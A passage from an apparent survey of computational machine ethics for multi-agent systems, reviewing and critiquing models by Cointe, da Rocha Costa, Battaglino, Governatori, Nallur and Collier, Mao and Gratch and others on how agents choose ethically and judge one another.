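The plain-language descriptions do not quite match the results. If `desFst` accepted every possible action that is not undesirable, it would accept everything that passes `nR`, but eight of the eleven actions pass `nR` and fail `desFst`. The code probably requires Robin to want the action, a stricter test than not minding it. Checking such an agent therefore requires reading the functions as well as their descriptions.

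Cointe and colleagues call these principles naive and say that capturing philosophers' theories would require more precise definitions. Each of the six depends only on whether an action is possible, desired and moral. None includes Kant's test of whether everyone could follow the same rule, or a utilitarian sum of welfare. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, criticise designers of artificial moral agents for using at most one specified moral theory, which they argue limits what the agents can do. Robin can rank many principles, which is a step towards what they want, but his six are too simple to count as moral theories.

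### A trader with environmental values

The 2017 version of the process runs in JaCaMo, a platform for programming multi-agent systems, on a simulated stock market. Fifty agents trade at random to create market activity. Ten more speculate without ethics, and another ten use the judgment process to choose their trades. Both kinds of speculator buy when the short-term average price is above the long-term average and sell when it is below, reversing the rule if the price moves unusually far from its recent average. For the ethical traders, this trading rule only determines which trades are desirable.

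The traders also believe that the energy company EDF produces nuclear power and that the electrical equipment company Legrand has an environmental label. Their main moral value is the environment, which includes promoting renewable energy, environmental reporting and fighting climate change. Trading in a nuclear producer goes against promoting renewable energy but supports fighting climate change. A trade in EDF is therefore both moral and immoral with respect to the same value, so the traders need a theory of the right to decide whether to make it.

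In ten thirty-minute simulations, the ethical traders made no trades in EDF. Nearly half of their trades were in Legrand, where the label gave them a moral reason to trade as well as the hope of profit. They traded in the other two companies, AB Science and Accor, only for profit and when a more ethical investment was not available.

These results confirm that the program follows its rules, but the EDF result also depends on how the programmers wrote them. The two principles that Cointe and colleagues describe in most detail both reject any action with an immoral mark. A moral mark cannot cancel an immoral one, so nuclear power's contribution to fighting climate change has no effect on the decision. A human investor who objected to nuclear power would probably sell EDF shares, but the traders never sold the ones they held at the start, because the value support treats any trade in nuclear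 shares as a step against renewable energy.

The code for the last step also does less than the paper describes. In the paper, the agent compares actions in lexicographic order, but the two published rules reject an action under a principle only if some other action passes a higher-ranked principle and fails the principle in question. In the 2017 version of Constant's case, all three answers pass P1, which has no principle above it, so the rules accept all three, whereas a lexicographic comparison would accept only refusing.

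Both versions of the model consider only immediate actions, and Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that it has no degrees of desire, capability or rightness. A trading agent therefore cannot want a profit of a hundred euros more than a profit of one, or treat one forbidden trade as much worse than another. In the 2017 paper, they add that they have not tried the model with uncertain consequences, and they suggest giving it a way to reason about causes.

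### Rules fixed in advance and rules learned from cases

A programmer can avoid this machinery by anticipating the situations an agent might face, applying the moral theory to each, and programming in what the agent should do. Cointe and colleagues give the example of Ronald Arkin's work on armed robots, where a drone's program can directly include the military rules of engagement. A program written this way contains the theory's conclusions about the foreseen situations, but not the values and reasons behind them.

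Fixed rules have the advantage that engineers can check them before the machine goes into use, and may even be able to prove that the machine complies with them. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) consider it clearly better, where possible, to build agents that do not make their own moral judgments, because people can evaluate the agents' moral choices in advance. They make an exception for unpredictable or very complex conditions, where explicit moral reasoning is the only option. An open agent society fits this description. Agents with fixed rules also cannot compare their ethics, because they have no representation of their own values to share.

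Another method, used by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, is to have a program infer general rules from many cases that ethicists have decided and apply them to new cases. The rules preserve the experts' pattern of judgment, at least for cases like those in the training set. The programmer must find the experts, choose the cases and decide which features of each case to record. If no feature records whether a patient understood the risks of refusing treatment, for example, the program cannot learn that this matters.

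Cointe and colleagues object that such a program may overfit or underfit its training cases, so nobody can guarantee how it will behave. They also say that it reasons by similarity and has no explicit description of its ethics. The second criticism is too strong for the Andersons' work, because they have used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces rules a person can read. Such a rule still does not explain why the experts judged as they did. If the experts disagreed or shared a mistaken intuition, the rule will reflect that.

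### Principles and obligations in logic

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia has encoded moral reasoning directly in logic programs, as have Ari Saptawijaya and Luís Moniz Pereira. Cointe and colleagues classify both approaches as translating established principles, such as the categorical imperative or the doctrine of double effect, into logic. This preserves more of the theory of the right than ranking naive principles does. The theory of the good usually remains a parameter, so the programmer has to specify which acts and effects are good or bad. Cointe and colleagues also object that each program judges an action by only one principle.

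The doctrine of double effect leaves much for a programmer to add. Its first condition requires a list of acts that are wrong in themselves. The second requires a record of what the agent intends, which a BDI agent can provide. The third requires a causal model of how each effect comes about, since a list of consequences does not show whether the bad effect produced the good one. The fourth requires a way to compare how serious the effects are.

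The host can save the fugitive by lying to the murderer. A program that classifies lying as wrong in itself rejects the lie at the first condition and never compares it with the death it prevents. If the program instead treats lying only as a bad effect to weigh, the lie passes the first condition but may fail the third, because the deception is how the host saves the fugitive. The logic can apply either classification consistently, but it cannot determine which is better.

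Vincent Wiegel and Jan van den Berg instead represent morality as constraints in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. They use DEAL, a system that van den Hoven and Lokhorst developed in *Deontic logic and computer-supported computer ethics* (2002) to represent moral discussion about information technology. DEAL combines deontic logic with the logics of knowledge and action, so it suits duties to inform people or to keep something from them. For example, a duty to make sure that someone knows a meeting has moved involves obligation, action and knowledge.

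Obligations and prohibitions can be encoded this way with little loss, but an agent cannot always satisfy all of them. If the host must neither lie nor help a murderer, his only permitted action is refusing to answer, and if he cannot refuse, no action is permitted. According to Cointe and colleagues, Wiegel and van den Berg treat ethical reasoning in such cases as adopting a less restrictive model of behaviour. The programmer still has to decide which constraint to relax, which is the choice Constant's case was meant to test.

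An agent also needs guidance after it has broken a constraint. If A has lied to C about the class, it may now have a duty to correct the lie, although it should not have lied in the first place. Deontic logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. Pigozzi and van der Torre include reasoning about such obligations among the field's challenges in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*. A program that excludes every forbidden action doesn't have to handle these duties until it relaxes a constraint.

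### Values that act through emotion

All of these methods treat a moral choice as a matter of rules or cases. In *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation*, Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo instead have an agent choose the plan it expects to feel best about. They want to create believable virtual companions and story characters, so an agent that sometimes gives in to temptation counts as a success.

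Each value in their model has a number for its importance to the agent, another for how far society shares it, and a list of conditions that violate it. Both numbers run from −1 to 1. When a violation condition becomes true, the value is "at stake" and the agent adopts the goal of restoring it. The agent then predicts four emotions for each plan:

- joy, from the personal goals that the plan achieves
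- distress, from the personal goals that it prevents
- pride, from the values that it restores
- self-reproach, from the values that it violates

To calculate joy or distress, the agent adds up the importance of the goals affected, multiplies by the plan's probability of success and divides by the effort the plan requires. It calculates pride and self-reproach the same way, but uses the sum of each value's importance and its degree of social support instead of the importance of goals. A plan's score is joy plus pride, minus distress and self-reproach, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest score.

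In the paper's example, Max wants a chocolate candy that belongs to Mary, and he can steal it or ask for it. Suppose the candy has an importance of 0.8, and honesty and social support each have an importance of 0.5. Stealing violates both values, so if it has a 90% chance of success and an effort of 1, it scores 0.9 × (0.8 − 1.0) = −0.18. Asking takes the same effort and has only a 50% chance of success, but it violates no value. It scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so Max asks.

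If society disapproves of honesty, so that its social support falls to −0.4, the score for stealing rises to 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.63. Max now steals, although honesty is as important to him as before. This is plausible for a character who fears other people's disapproval, but it makes honesty work more like a convention than a moral norm.

Strangely, making stealing harder can improve its score, because the formula divides self-reproach as well as joy by effort. If stealing took twice as much effort in the original case, its score would rise from −0.18 to −0.09. The published procedure also lacks an option to do nothing. It starts from the lowest possible score and accepts any plan that beats it, so if stealing were Max's only plan, he would steal however much he valued honesty. Battaglino and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that Max would drop the goal in this situation. A programmer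 could make him do so by adding a plan to do nothing, with a score of zero.

This approach represents the relative importance of values and the strength of temptation. Cointe and colleagues' model has no degrees, so it cannot represent either. The programmer has to supply the numbers, and the theory of the right becomes a single sum. Cointe and colleagues object that values in this approach serve only as sources of emotion, whereas an agent should be able to distinguish its desires from its moral motives and explain how it reconciled them. Max's program does keep personal and moral goals in separate sets, so it could report how much each contributed to his choice. It could not explain why chocolate and honesty have the relative weights they do, because the programmer entered those weights.

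When they published the model, Battaglino and colleagues had not implemented it or tested whether its equations match human behaviour. Battaglino and Damiano later ran a preliminary experiment on whether the agent was suitable as a character in stories where moral values are at stake. Success in that experiment would show that the agent makes a convincing character, but not that it chooses well.

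## Judging another agent whose reasons are partly unknown

An agent judging its own options can supply every input to the four-step judgment process, but when it judges another agent, it may know only the act. Cointe and colleagues have the judge run the same process anyway, filling each input either with its own beliefs and rules or with what it knows of the other agent's. The process produces a set of moral actions and a set of rightful actions, and the judge checks whether the observed act is in each. An act can be in only one set. For example, the starving orphan's theft could be rightful but not moral.

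### Whose beliefs and whose rules

| Judgment | Beliefs, desires and available actions | Moral rules and value supports | Ethical principles and their ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | the judge's | the judge's | the judge's |
| Partial: knows the situation | the judged agent's | the judge's | the judge's |
| Partial: knows the theory of the good | either agent's | the judged agent's | the judge's |
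| Partial: knows the theory of the right | either agent's | either agent's | the judged agent's |
| Full | the judged agent's | the judged agent's | the judged agent's |

An agent that knows another agent's theory of the good can judge that agent by duties it does not share. For instance, a patient's assistant could assess a medical agent by the medical code of ethics. The assistant would also need a list of the medical agent's possible actions, because moral rules can refer to specific acts, such as prescribing a drug, that the assistant cannot perform.

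A judge that knows another agent's theory of the right can work out which actions are rightful under that theory and compare them with those rightful under its own. If the two sets match even though the agents hold different moral rules, their principles lead to the same conclusions in that situation. An agent can also use this method to predict how others will judge it. For example, before inventing a class to avoid C's meeting, scheduling assistant A could have worked out what C would think of the lie.

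The word "informed" here covers both having information about an agent and adopting that agent's standards. Robin Hood could know all of Prince John's rules and still use only his own to judge him. In a full judgment, Robin Hood replaces all his rules with Prince John's, so the verdict shows only whether Prince John followed his own ethics. A hypocrite would fail, but an agent that faithfully followed cruel rules would pass. More information therefore does not make a full judgment a better moral verdict than a partial one.

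All the judgments assume that both agents use the same vocabulary of values and valuations. If Little John meant something different by "generous", exchanging beliefs and rules would not reveal it. Cointe and colleagues also do not specify whether the judge gets its information by asking, by inference or from common knowledge.

### Little John's gift to Peter

In the Robin Hood program, Robin believes that Paul is the only poor agent, and his only rightful action is to give to Paul. The programmers then add the belief that Little John has given to Peter. Robin judges this blindly and calls Little John unethical, because giving to Peter is not one of Robin's rightful actions.

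Next, the programmers replace Robin's beliefs with Little John's, according to which Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Robin's rule that generosity to the poor is moral now applies to Peter. Giving to Peter is possible and moral, and Robin does not desire it, so it passes `dutNR`, the highest-ranked principle that any action passes. Robin now judges Little John ethical.

Robin judges the same gift by the same moral rules in both runs. His blind verdict shows whether the gift was right given what he believes about Peter and Paul. His second verdict shows whether Little John did what Robin would have done in his place. A judge that stored only one of these verdicts could not distinguish a mistaken gift from a selfish one.

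But in the second judgment, the judge accepts Little John's belief without considering how he came to hold it. The verdict would be the same if Peter had been wearing a fur coat and Little John had not bothered to look. The judge also needs to know that the belief is sincere, because an agent willing to lie about having a class to avoid a meeting could also lie about its beliefs to avoid blame.

Evolutionary theorists have studied a similar contrast in people. *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* uses a game-theoretic model, in which individuals judge one another from their own subjective perspectives, to examine why the habit of taking another person's perspective would evolve and why it would survive competition from egocentric judges. A designer can program this habit into artificial agents, but in an open society those agents will still meet judges that lack it.

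### When the second-best act counts as unethical

Under the blind rule, an agent judges an act ethical only if it is among the agent's own rightful actions. Robin has only one such action out of eleven. If Little John waits, Robin judges him unethical, even though none of Robin's rules forbids waiting. Robin would also judge him unethical for stealing from Prince John, although Robin wants to do this himself and would rank it next if he could not give to Paul.

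The rule fails because it judges acts with a procedure meant for choosing them. That procedure identifies the best option, but a judge needs to separate acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. The program has no verdict for an act that is acceptable but not the best.

One repair would be to accept any act that passes some lower-ranked principle. All eleven actions pass `nR`, so using it as the threshold would excuse waiting, but it would also excuse stealing from Marian, who is not one of the rich agents Robin wants to rob. To excuse waiting but not this theft, the programmer would also have to add a moral rule against stealing from people who are not rich. Cointe and colleagues plan a different extension, which would measure how far an act is from being rightful. This could distinguish waiting from theft, but someone would still have to set the maximum acceptable distance.

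In blind judgment, Robin also judges Little John by Robin's own desires and abilities. If Robin ranked `desNR` first, his rightful actions would include courting Marian, because he desires her, so he would call Little John ethical for courting Marian and unethical for giving to Paul. Robin would also judge a poor Little John unethical for not giving, even though poor agents in this program cannot give. A judge that knows Little John's situation avoids both errors because it uses Little John's desires and available actions.

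Another flaw in the published code is that it assigns a verdict to the agent instead of to each act. This is easy to miss because the test case involves only one act. Little John counts as ethical if at least one of his recorded acts is rightful, and as unethical only if none is. If he gave to Paul once and stole from Marian every day, Robin would still judge him ethical. To judge repeated conduct, the program would need to store a separate verdict for each act.

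### Judging an individual as one of a kind

Da Rocha Costa argues that a judge can never fully know the individual it is judging. An agent builds its moral model of another from piecemeal observations, so the model is always incomplete. An incomplete description fits every agent that shares the recorded features, and therefore describes a class. A judge that applies it to an individual presumes that the individual fully fits the class. Da Rocha Costa calls this presumption a prejudice, and he warns that the judge can easily extend its verdict to everyone else it places in the class. He still thinks agents need such models, because they give a group the minimum mutual understanding it needs to exist.

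He represents prejudice by adding a part called `GIds` to the moral model. It pairs a group with an assigned identity, the set of conducts that the modelling agent considers typical of the group's members. A prejudiced judge then replaces what the individual did with something typical of the group.

Suppose warehouse robot A has often seen robots from one manufacturer take reserved stock. It now sees robot B, from the same manufacturer, carrying a pallet that nobody has reserved, and records that B has taken reserved stock. A then blames B because it applies its judgment rule correctly to a false record.

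Da Rocha Costa's argument does not show that every judgment is prejudiced in this sense. No finite description captures everything about an agent, but a judge can assess one act without a complete description. When A saw B take D's pallet at 10:00, A recorded B, the act and the time. A could have been wrong about the reservation, but it had not substituted typical conduct for what B actually did. The argument is more convincing for what A cannot see, such as B's beliefs, its norms and what it will do tomorrow. To judge B by B's own beliefs without asking what they are, A has to guess, and its best guess may be what similar robots usually believe.

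Evidence about an individual can weaken a guess based on its group. Suppose A has seen robots from B's manufacturer in ten situations where they could have taken reserved stock, and they took it in eight. With no other information, A estimates that B would do so 80% of the time. If B then respects ten reservations in a row and A pools all the cases, the estimate falls to 8 out of 20, or 40%. After thirty in a row, it is 8 out of 40, or 20%. The group's record still affects the estimate, but its influence shrinks as A sees more of B's own behaviour.

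This works only if A records what B really does. If A substitutes the typical conduct each time, it will record thirty thefts that never happened, and its estimate will rise to 38 out of 40, or 95%. A programmer can prevent this by marking each entry as observed or inferred and never counting inferred entries as new evidence.

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Éthique collective dans les systèmes multi-agents*, give an example in which knowledge of an individual should override the category he belongs to. Little John steals a large sum from a rich man and becomes rich. Robin knows enough about Little John's ethics to expect him to give the money to the poor, so he should perhaps not treat him as an ordinary rich man. They also point out that moral rules can apply to judging itself. An agent might consider it immoral to judge another if its own perception is unreliable or it has seen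 the behaviour too few times.

People seem to need information about both individuals and groups. *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping* models people who treat members of their own social circle according to direct experience and everyone else according to their identity group. An agent in an open society is in a similar position, because it has a history with some members and none with new arrivals.

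### Learning what another agent values

If an agent does not state its ethics, a judge may have to infer them. Cointe and colleagues suggest counting how often the agent's acts follow a given moral rule and how often they break it. In their example, Little John believes that stealing from the poor is immoral, while Friar Tuck believes that all stealing is bad. Suppose neither has ever robbed a poor man. This record fits both rules, so the judge cannot tell from it who holds which rule. The judge needs to see what each does when he has the chance to rob a rich man.

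The example also shows that ethical similarity can be one-sided, which a single similarity score can't represent. Anyone who obeys Tuck's rule also obeys Little John's, so Little John will never have reason to criticise Tuck for theft, but Tuck will criticise Little John if he robs a rich man.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer values from what an agent does and from the preferences it expresses. They separate what a value means in a given setting, which they call its grounding, from how much weight an agent gives it. For agent j, performing action a in state s, the reward is

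`R_j(s, a) = W_j · R(s, a)`

where `R(s, a)` is a list of numbers, one for each value, that says how well the action serves that value, and `W_j` lists the agent's weights. An agent with weights of 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for speed would choose a safer route unless it were much slower.

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. As Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. In one of their two simulated test cases, drivers choose routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's, and correlations between values make the weights harder to learn. If the fastest road also uses the least fuel, we can't tell whether a driver who takes it cares about time or about fuel. Tuck's rule and Little John's are hard to distinguish for the same reason.

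Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the demonstrated behaviour is optimal for the agent's own reward. This makes the method a poor basis for a full judgment, which is meant to show whether an agent lives up to its own values. Suppose a trader claims to care about the environment but buys whatever is most profitable. The method will infer that the trader gives the environment little weight, and a judge using those weights will find that the trader has been true to its values. To detect the hypocrisy, the judge needs separate evidence of what the trader professes. The judge can get some of this evidence by asking the trader which of two courses of action it prefers, provided the trader answers honestly.

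*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a whole society. Agents compare pairs of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and each agent says which trajectory it prefers overall and which better serves each value. The algorithm then learns one shared grounding, sorts the agents into clusters, and represents each agent by its cluster's weights. This is close to what da Rocha Costa describes, judging an individual based on a model of a class.

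Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also define "representativeness", a measure of how well the clusters fit their agents. It is 1 minus the average discordance between each agent's preferences and those of its cluster, where discordance is the fraction of trajectory pairs that two rankings order differently. A score of 1 means that every agent's preferences match its cluster's exactly.

Representativeness is an average, so a high score can hide an agent that does not fit its cluster. If nine agents agree with their clusters on every pair and a tenth disagrees on 60% of them, the average discordance is 0.06 and representativeness is 0.94. But a judge that used the cluster's weights for the tenth agent would be wrong more often than right. A judge should check an agent's own discordance before applying its cluster's weights.

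The method assumes that members of a society nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much they care about it. A measure called coherence tests this assumption by comparing the shared grounding with each agent's own answers about single values. If coherence is low, a judge's disagreement with another agent may be about what a value such as generosity means rather than how important it is.

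Both papers combine values in a weighted sum. This suits a consequentialist agent better than one with absolute rules, because a large enough gain in one value can always make up for a loss in another. The model would represent Tuck's conviction that all stealing is bad as a very large weight on honesty, and would predict that he steals if the benefit is big enough.

### Conflicts between rules and contradictions between judges

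Better information about Little John's beliefs can reverse Robin's verdict, but some disagreements remain even with full information. Da Rocha Costa calls it a moral contradiction when two agents or groups reach opposing judgments because of a moral conflict, in which one rule permits or requires what another forbids.

In the warehouse, "ship urgent" requires B to take the pallet and "no taking" forbids it, so the rules conflict. If B praises itself for the act and A blames it, their judgments contradict each other. The rules would conflict even if neither agent said anything. Robin, judging Little John blind, may disagree with him about the gift to Peter even though they share the same moral rules, because they disagree about who is poor. By da Rocha Costa's definition this is not a moral contradiction, and they could settle it by finding out how much money Peter has.

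Da Rocha Costa adds that a contradiction becomes objective only when both agents treat their own point of view as that of the external observer O. Until then, A can accept that B's act is wrong by A's norms and right by B's. Once each insists that its own view is objectively true, O would find at least one of them mistaken. This makes sense for a factual dispute, such as whether the pallet had a reservation, but no log can settle a dispute about the norms themselves. Da Rocha Costa is most concerned about agent societies that act as intermediaries between human groups, since the people in those groups may present their own moral views as objective.

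Disagreement among judges can also harm a society. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* summarises models in which people help those with good reputations. Cooperation thrives in these models when everyone agrees about reputations, but it can collapse when opinions are private and differ, because people start to see one another's behaviour as unjustified and reputations decay. For example, if C refuses to help A because it considers A a liar, B may think A is honest and so lower its opinion of C.

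### Choosing a moral theory by dialogue

One response is to have the agents agree on a common set of rules. *Dialogues on moral theories* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2018) defines a formal procedure for this. Its "moral theories" are sets of rules with an order of priority, so they are more like legal codes than like utilitarianism. Each theory has a utility for every agent and a total utility for the society.

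They sketch two ways to calculate these utilities. One adds up the value to an agent of each rule in the theory, and the other adds up the value of the conclusions that follow from the rules. Because rules can support opposing conclusions, both methods count only the rules or conclusions that survive objections.

A dialogue starts from an initial theory. In each round the agents propose theories, and a choice function selects one of them. The dialogue ends when nobody has anything to propose. Governatori and colleagues consider four choice functions:

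- Utility maximising: choose the theory with the highest total utility.
- Pareto: choose a theory to which no other proposal is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- Maximin: choose the theory under which the worst-off agent does best.
- Impartial: choose a theory at random, with equal probability for each.

Utility maximising comes from rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that would produce the most welfare. Maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles self-interested people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He argued that they would allow inequalities only when these most benefit the least advantaged.

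The paper illustrates the choice functions with three agents and a dispute about tax. The current theory is T0, and the agents propose T1, T2 and T3.

| Theory | Salaried high earner | Tax evader | Low earner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0: current rules | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| T1: higher taxes on the rich, subsidies for the poor, severe punishment for evasion | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| T2: higher taxes on the rich, subsidies for the poor, shorter prison sentences for tax fraud | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
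| T3: amnesty for tax evasion | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Maximising total utility selects T1, and maximin selects T2. Governatori and colleagues report that the Pareto choice is T3, but T1, T2 and T3 are all Pareto optimal under their definition, because moving from any of them to another makes somebody worse off. T3 is, however, the only proposal that improves on T0 for someone without harming anyone.

This difference undermines one of the paper's formal results. Governatori and colleagues claim that a dialogue with a Pareto choice function ends with a theory that is Pareto optimal among all the theories proposed, as long as the current theory is always among the proposals. Suppose the first round selects T1, as the definition allows, and the only proposals in the second round are to keep T1 or return to T0. The high earner prefers T0, so T0 is Pareto optimal between these two, and the choice function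 may select it. If the dialogue stops there, it ends with T0, even though T3 was available in the first round and is better than T0 for the tax evader and worse for nobody. The corresponding results for total utility and maximin still hold, because those criteria rank all the theories on a single scale.

The example also raises doubts about whether the results are just. The amnesty counts as an improvement because the comparison starts with the evader already evading tax. Maximin rules out T1 because punishment reduces the evader's utility to zero, making the evader the worst-off agent. Neither criterion depends on whether an agent deserves its position.

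The impartial choice is a random draw, which has little in common with Rawls's idea that people should choose without knowing who they will be. Each proposal has an equal chance, so an agent that submitted ten slightly different versions of its favourite theory would have ten chances of winning. Governatori and colleagues do say, though, that they are not trying to reproduce Rawls's own justification of maximin.

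The procedure assumes that everyone's utilities are known and comparable. An agent that could exaggerate its losses under a theory could steer the outcome. The procedure also assumes a choice function, and the tax example shows that the outcome depends on which one the designer picks. If agents disagree about whether total welfare or the worst-off matters more, the designer's choice settles the question for them. The procedure is mainly useful for letting a designer compare what different criteria would recommend from the same proposals.

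### Negotiating a code of conduct

Nallur and Collier would let a moral code emerge from repeated interaction instead of having the designer choose a criterion. They draw on David Hume, who held that we recognise moral good and evil through the pleasure of approval and the uneasiness of disapproval we feel when we consider an action impartially. They take this to mean that ethics is socially constructed and varies with a society's long-term conditions, so they expect different societies of machines to develop different codes.

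Nallur and Collier's design has agents play a tournament of different games, because human ethical standards do not seem to be specific to one kind of situation. The tournament might begin with a hundred rounds of the Minority Game, in which players win by making the choice that fewer others make. A hundred rounds of the iterated prisoner's dilemma might follow, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

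Each agent can simulate the consequences of its actions and recognise other agents from one game to the next. It can also propose a rule of behaviour for a particular context, which the others accept or reject. A rule that lasts through repeated games becomes part of a code of conduct, a set of permissions, obligations and prohibitions. Agents that do well survive and reproduce, so codes that benefit their holders should spread. The code that most agents hold at the end of the tournament is that society's ethics.

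This proposal avoids having to measure social welfare, but it makes strong assumptions about the agents' relationships. Nallur and Collier rely on a result from game theory that mutual help can be stable when players know they will meet again and can easily monitor one another. In an open society, an agent could cheat and leave, or return under another name. They also stipulate that an agent never breaks a code it has agreed to. This excludes much of the problem, since an agent often has the most to gain by breaking an agreement that others keep.

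A stable code is also not necessarily fair. The code depends partly on each agent's capabilities and negotiating strength, so a weak agent may accept poor terms because refusing would leave it worse off. Nallur and Collier acknowledge that the agents might agree on a code that people find unpalatable, and suggest using a formal grammar to make certain codes impossible to express. Someone would then have to decide in advance which codes to exclude, which brings back part of the designer's role.

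They presented the design in 2019 as work in progress and reported no results, so it is still unknown whether agents in such a tournament would settle on any common code, let alone one that people would recognise as ethical.

### The ethics of a group

Agreement can be limited to a group within the society. In their 2017 paper on groups, Cointe and colleagues define collective ethics as the moral rules and ethical principles that guide agents' choices as they interact in temporary coalitions or lasting organisations. This position paper outlines problems but offers no implementation.

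A collective ethics can be implicit or explicit. An implicit one exists only in the similarity of the members' individual ethics. For example, Robin and Little John might start a group, the Merry Companions, because they notice that they make similar ethical judgements. An explicit one is written into the organisation, which can require newcomers to accept it. For example, a hospital could give agents access to patient data only if they adopt the medical code of ethics. Members might also build an explicit code together by argument. Dissenters might copy an existing code, remove the part they object to, and found a new organisation.

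To find the ethics a group shares, a program would have to compare what the members' rules imply, and not just how they are worded. Robin, Little John and Tuck all hold that taxing the poor is immoral and that giving to them is moral. Robin and Little John also have a rule against stealing from the poor, while Tuck has a broader rule against all stealing. If we defined the group's ethics as only the rules all three have, it would contain nothing about theft, even though none of them would approve of stealing from the poor.

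Suppose Tuck joins the Merry Companions, who rob the rich. Cointe and colleagues consider several ways to handle the clash between his ethics and the group's. The group could treat Tuck's rule as an exception, or it could change its own ethics to accommodate him. Tuck could set his individual ethics aside. If neither side will give way, he can limit himself to acts that both sets of rules approve, such as giving to the poor, but this works only while the group does not need him for a robbery.

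Meanwhile, the Sheriff of Nottingham has founded a group called the Soldiers to enforce the rule against stealing. When he learns that Tuck has joined the Merry Companions, he may change his judgment of Tuck without ever having seen him steal. This is a judgment by assigned group identity, and it has some basis because an organisation's explicit code gives some evidence of how its members behave. The strength of this evidence depends on the terms on which Tuck joined. The Sheriff has reason to suspect Tuck if the Merry Companions required him to adopt their ethics, but if they allowed him to keep his own rule, the Sheriff is blaming the only member of the group who agrees with him about theft.

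## Inferring blame from cause, foresight and intention

A log can record that at 10:00 warehouse robot B took a pallet reserved for D. To decide whether B is to blame, another robot must also work out whether B knew about the reservation, whether it had a choice, and what it was trying to achieve. People routinely make such inferences, and some computational models of blame are partly based on psychologists' accounts of how.

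### From a bad event to blame

Attribution theory is the branch of social psychology that studies how people assign causes to behaviour and events. Fritz Heider set it out in 1958, and Kelly Shaver and Bernard Weiner later developed models of how people assign responsibility and blame. Mao and Gratch (2012) draw on both in *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*. In their summary, an observer first checks whether an agent caused the harm. If a shelf collapses by itself, D loses its pallet but nobody is responsible. An agent that did cause the harm is responsible unless somebody coerced it, in which case some or all of the responsibility passes to the coercer. The degree of responsibility depends mainly on whether the agent intended the outcome, and also on whether it foresaw it. Blame increases with the degree of responsibility and the severity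 of the outcome.

The intention that matters most is the intention to bring about the outcome. B may intend to take the pallet without intending to leave D short of stock. A failed attempt can reveal the same intention as a successful one, so people may blame the agent almost as much for it.

In Shaver's model, observers assess causality first and consider justifications and excuses last. Weiner's model does not require a strict sequence. It also connects judgment with emotion, because people respond differently to an outcome when they think the person could have controlled it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that supports this part of the theory.

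Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, arrange the questions differently:

1. Did something happen that violates a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it?
3. Did the agent act intentionally?
4. If so, what were its reasons? If not, did it have a duty to prevent the event, and was it able to?

B took the pallet intentionally, so A should consider B's reason, which was an urgent order. If B had instead knocked the pallet off a shelf by accident, its reasons would be irrelevant, and A would need to know whether B was supposed to check its clearance and whether its sensors could have detected the pallet. This branch covers negligence, and it allows heavy blame for unintended harm.

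Voiklis and Malle, in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, also separate blame from two simpler judgments. An event can be bad even if nobody caused it, while only an intentional action can be wrong. Blame is directed at an agent for a norm violation, whether or not the violation was intentional. Good evidence shows that people use information about intention when they judge, but Voiklis and Malle say that experiments on the detailed causal steps are still lacking. Some research suggests that a quick moral verdict can also affect what the observer later concludes about intention. A program can follow the four questions in order more strictly than people probably do.

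### Plans, orders and coercion

Mao and Gratch built their model for virtual characters in a military training system, who had to react to a trainee's decisions as people would. The model takes as input what agents are observed to do and say to one another. It also needs a plan library, which lists each action's preconditions and effects, the agent that performs it, and the agent with authority over it. An abstract action breaks down into either steps that must all happen or alternatives to choose from.

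The observer uses seventeen rules to draw conclusions from dialogue. If a speaker informs a hearer of something, both of them know it afterwards. An order shows that the speaker intends the act, and it obliges the hearer to perform it. If the hearer then accepts without having shown any willingness, the speaker has coerced the hearer, and the evidence is clearer if the hearer objected first. A counter-proposal shows that both parties know of an alternative. Each rule applies only if the observer has no contradictory belief.

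The first of these rules assumes that speakers are honest. When scheduling assistant A told C that there was a class, an observer using the rule would conclude that A knew there was a class. To recognise the lie, the observer would need separate evidence about A's beliefs.

Another twenty-six rules use the plan library, and several of them determine how far coercion extends. Suppose a supervisor robot commands B to fill an urgent order. B can take D's reserved pallet or fetch free stock from a distant aisle. Both options fill the order, but only the first deprives D of its pallet. Under Mao and Gratch's rules, the supervisor has coerced B into filling the order but not into depriving D, so if B takes the pallet, B is responsible for D's loss. If the supervisor had specifically commanded B to take D's pallet, the supervisor would be responsible instead.

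If an obstruction closed the distant aisle, D's pallet would be the only stock B could reach. The published rules count the taking as coerced in this case, but Mao and Gratch did not implement that rule in the Java program they used for their experiments. The program could therefore blame B for not choosing an option that B did not have.

To find who is responsible for an outcome, the algorithm starts with the agent whose action directly caused it. If the agent with authority over that action coerced the outcome, responsibility moves to that agent, and the algorithm repeats the check one level up until it finds no coercion. The final agent's degree of responsibility is high if that agent intended the outcome, low if it did not, and medium if the evidence is unclear. The intensity of blame is this degree multiplied by the utility of the outcome.

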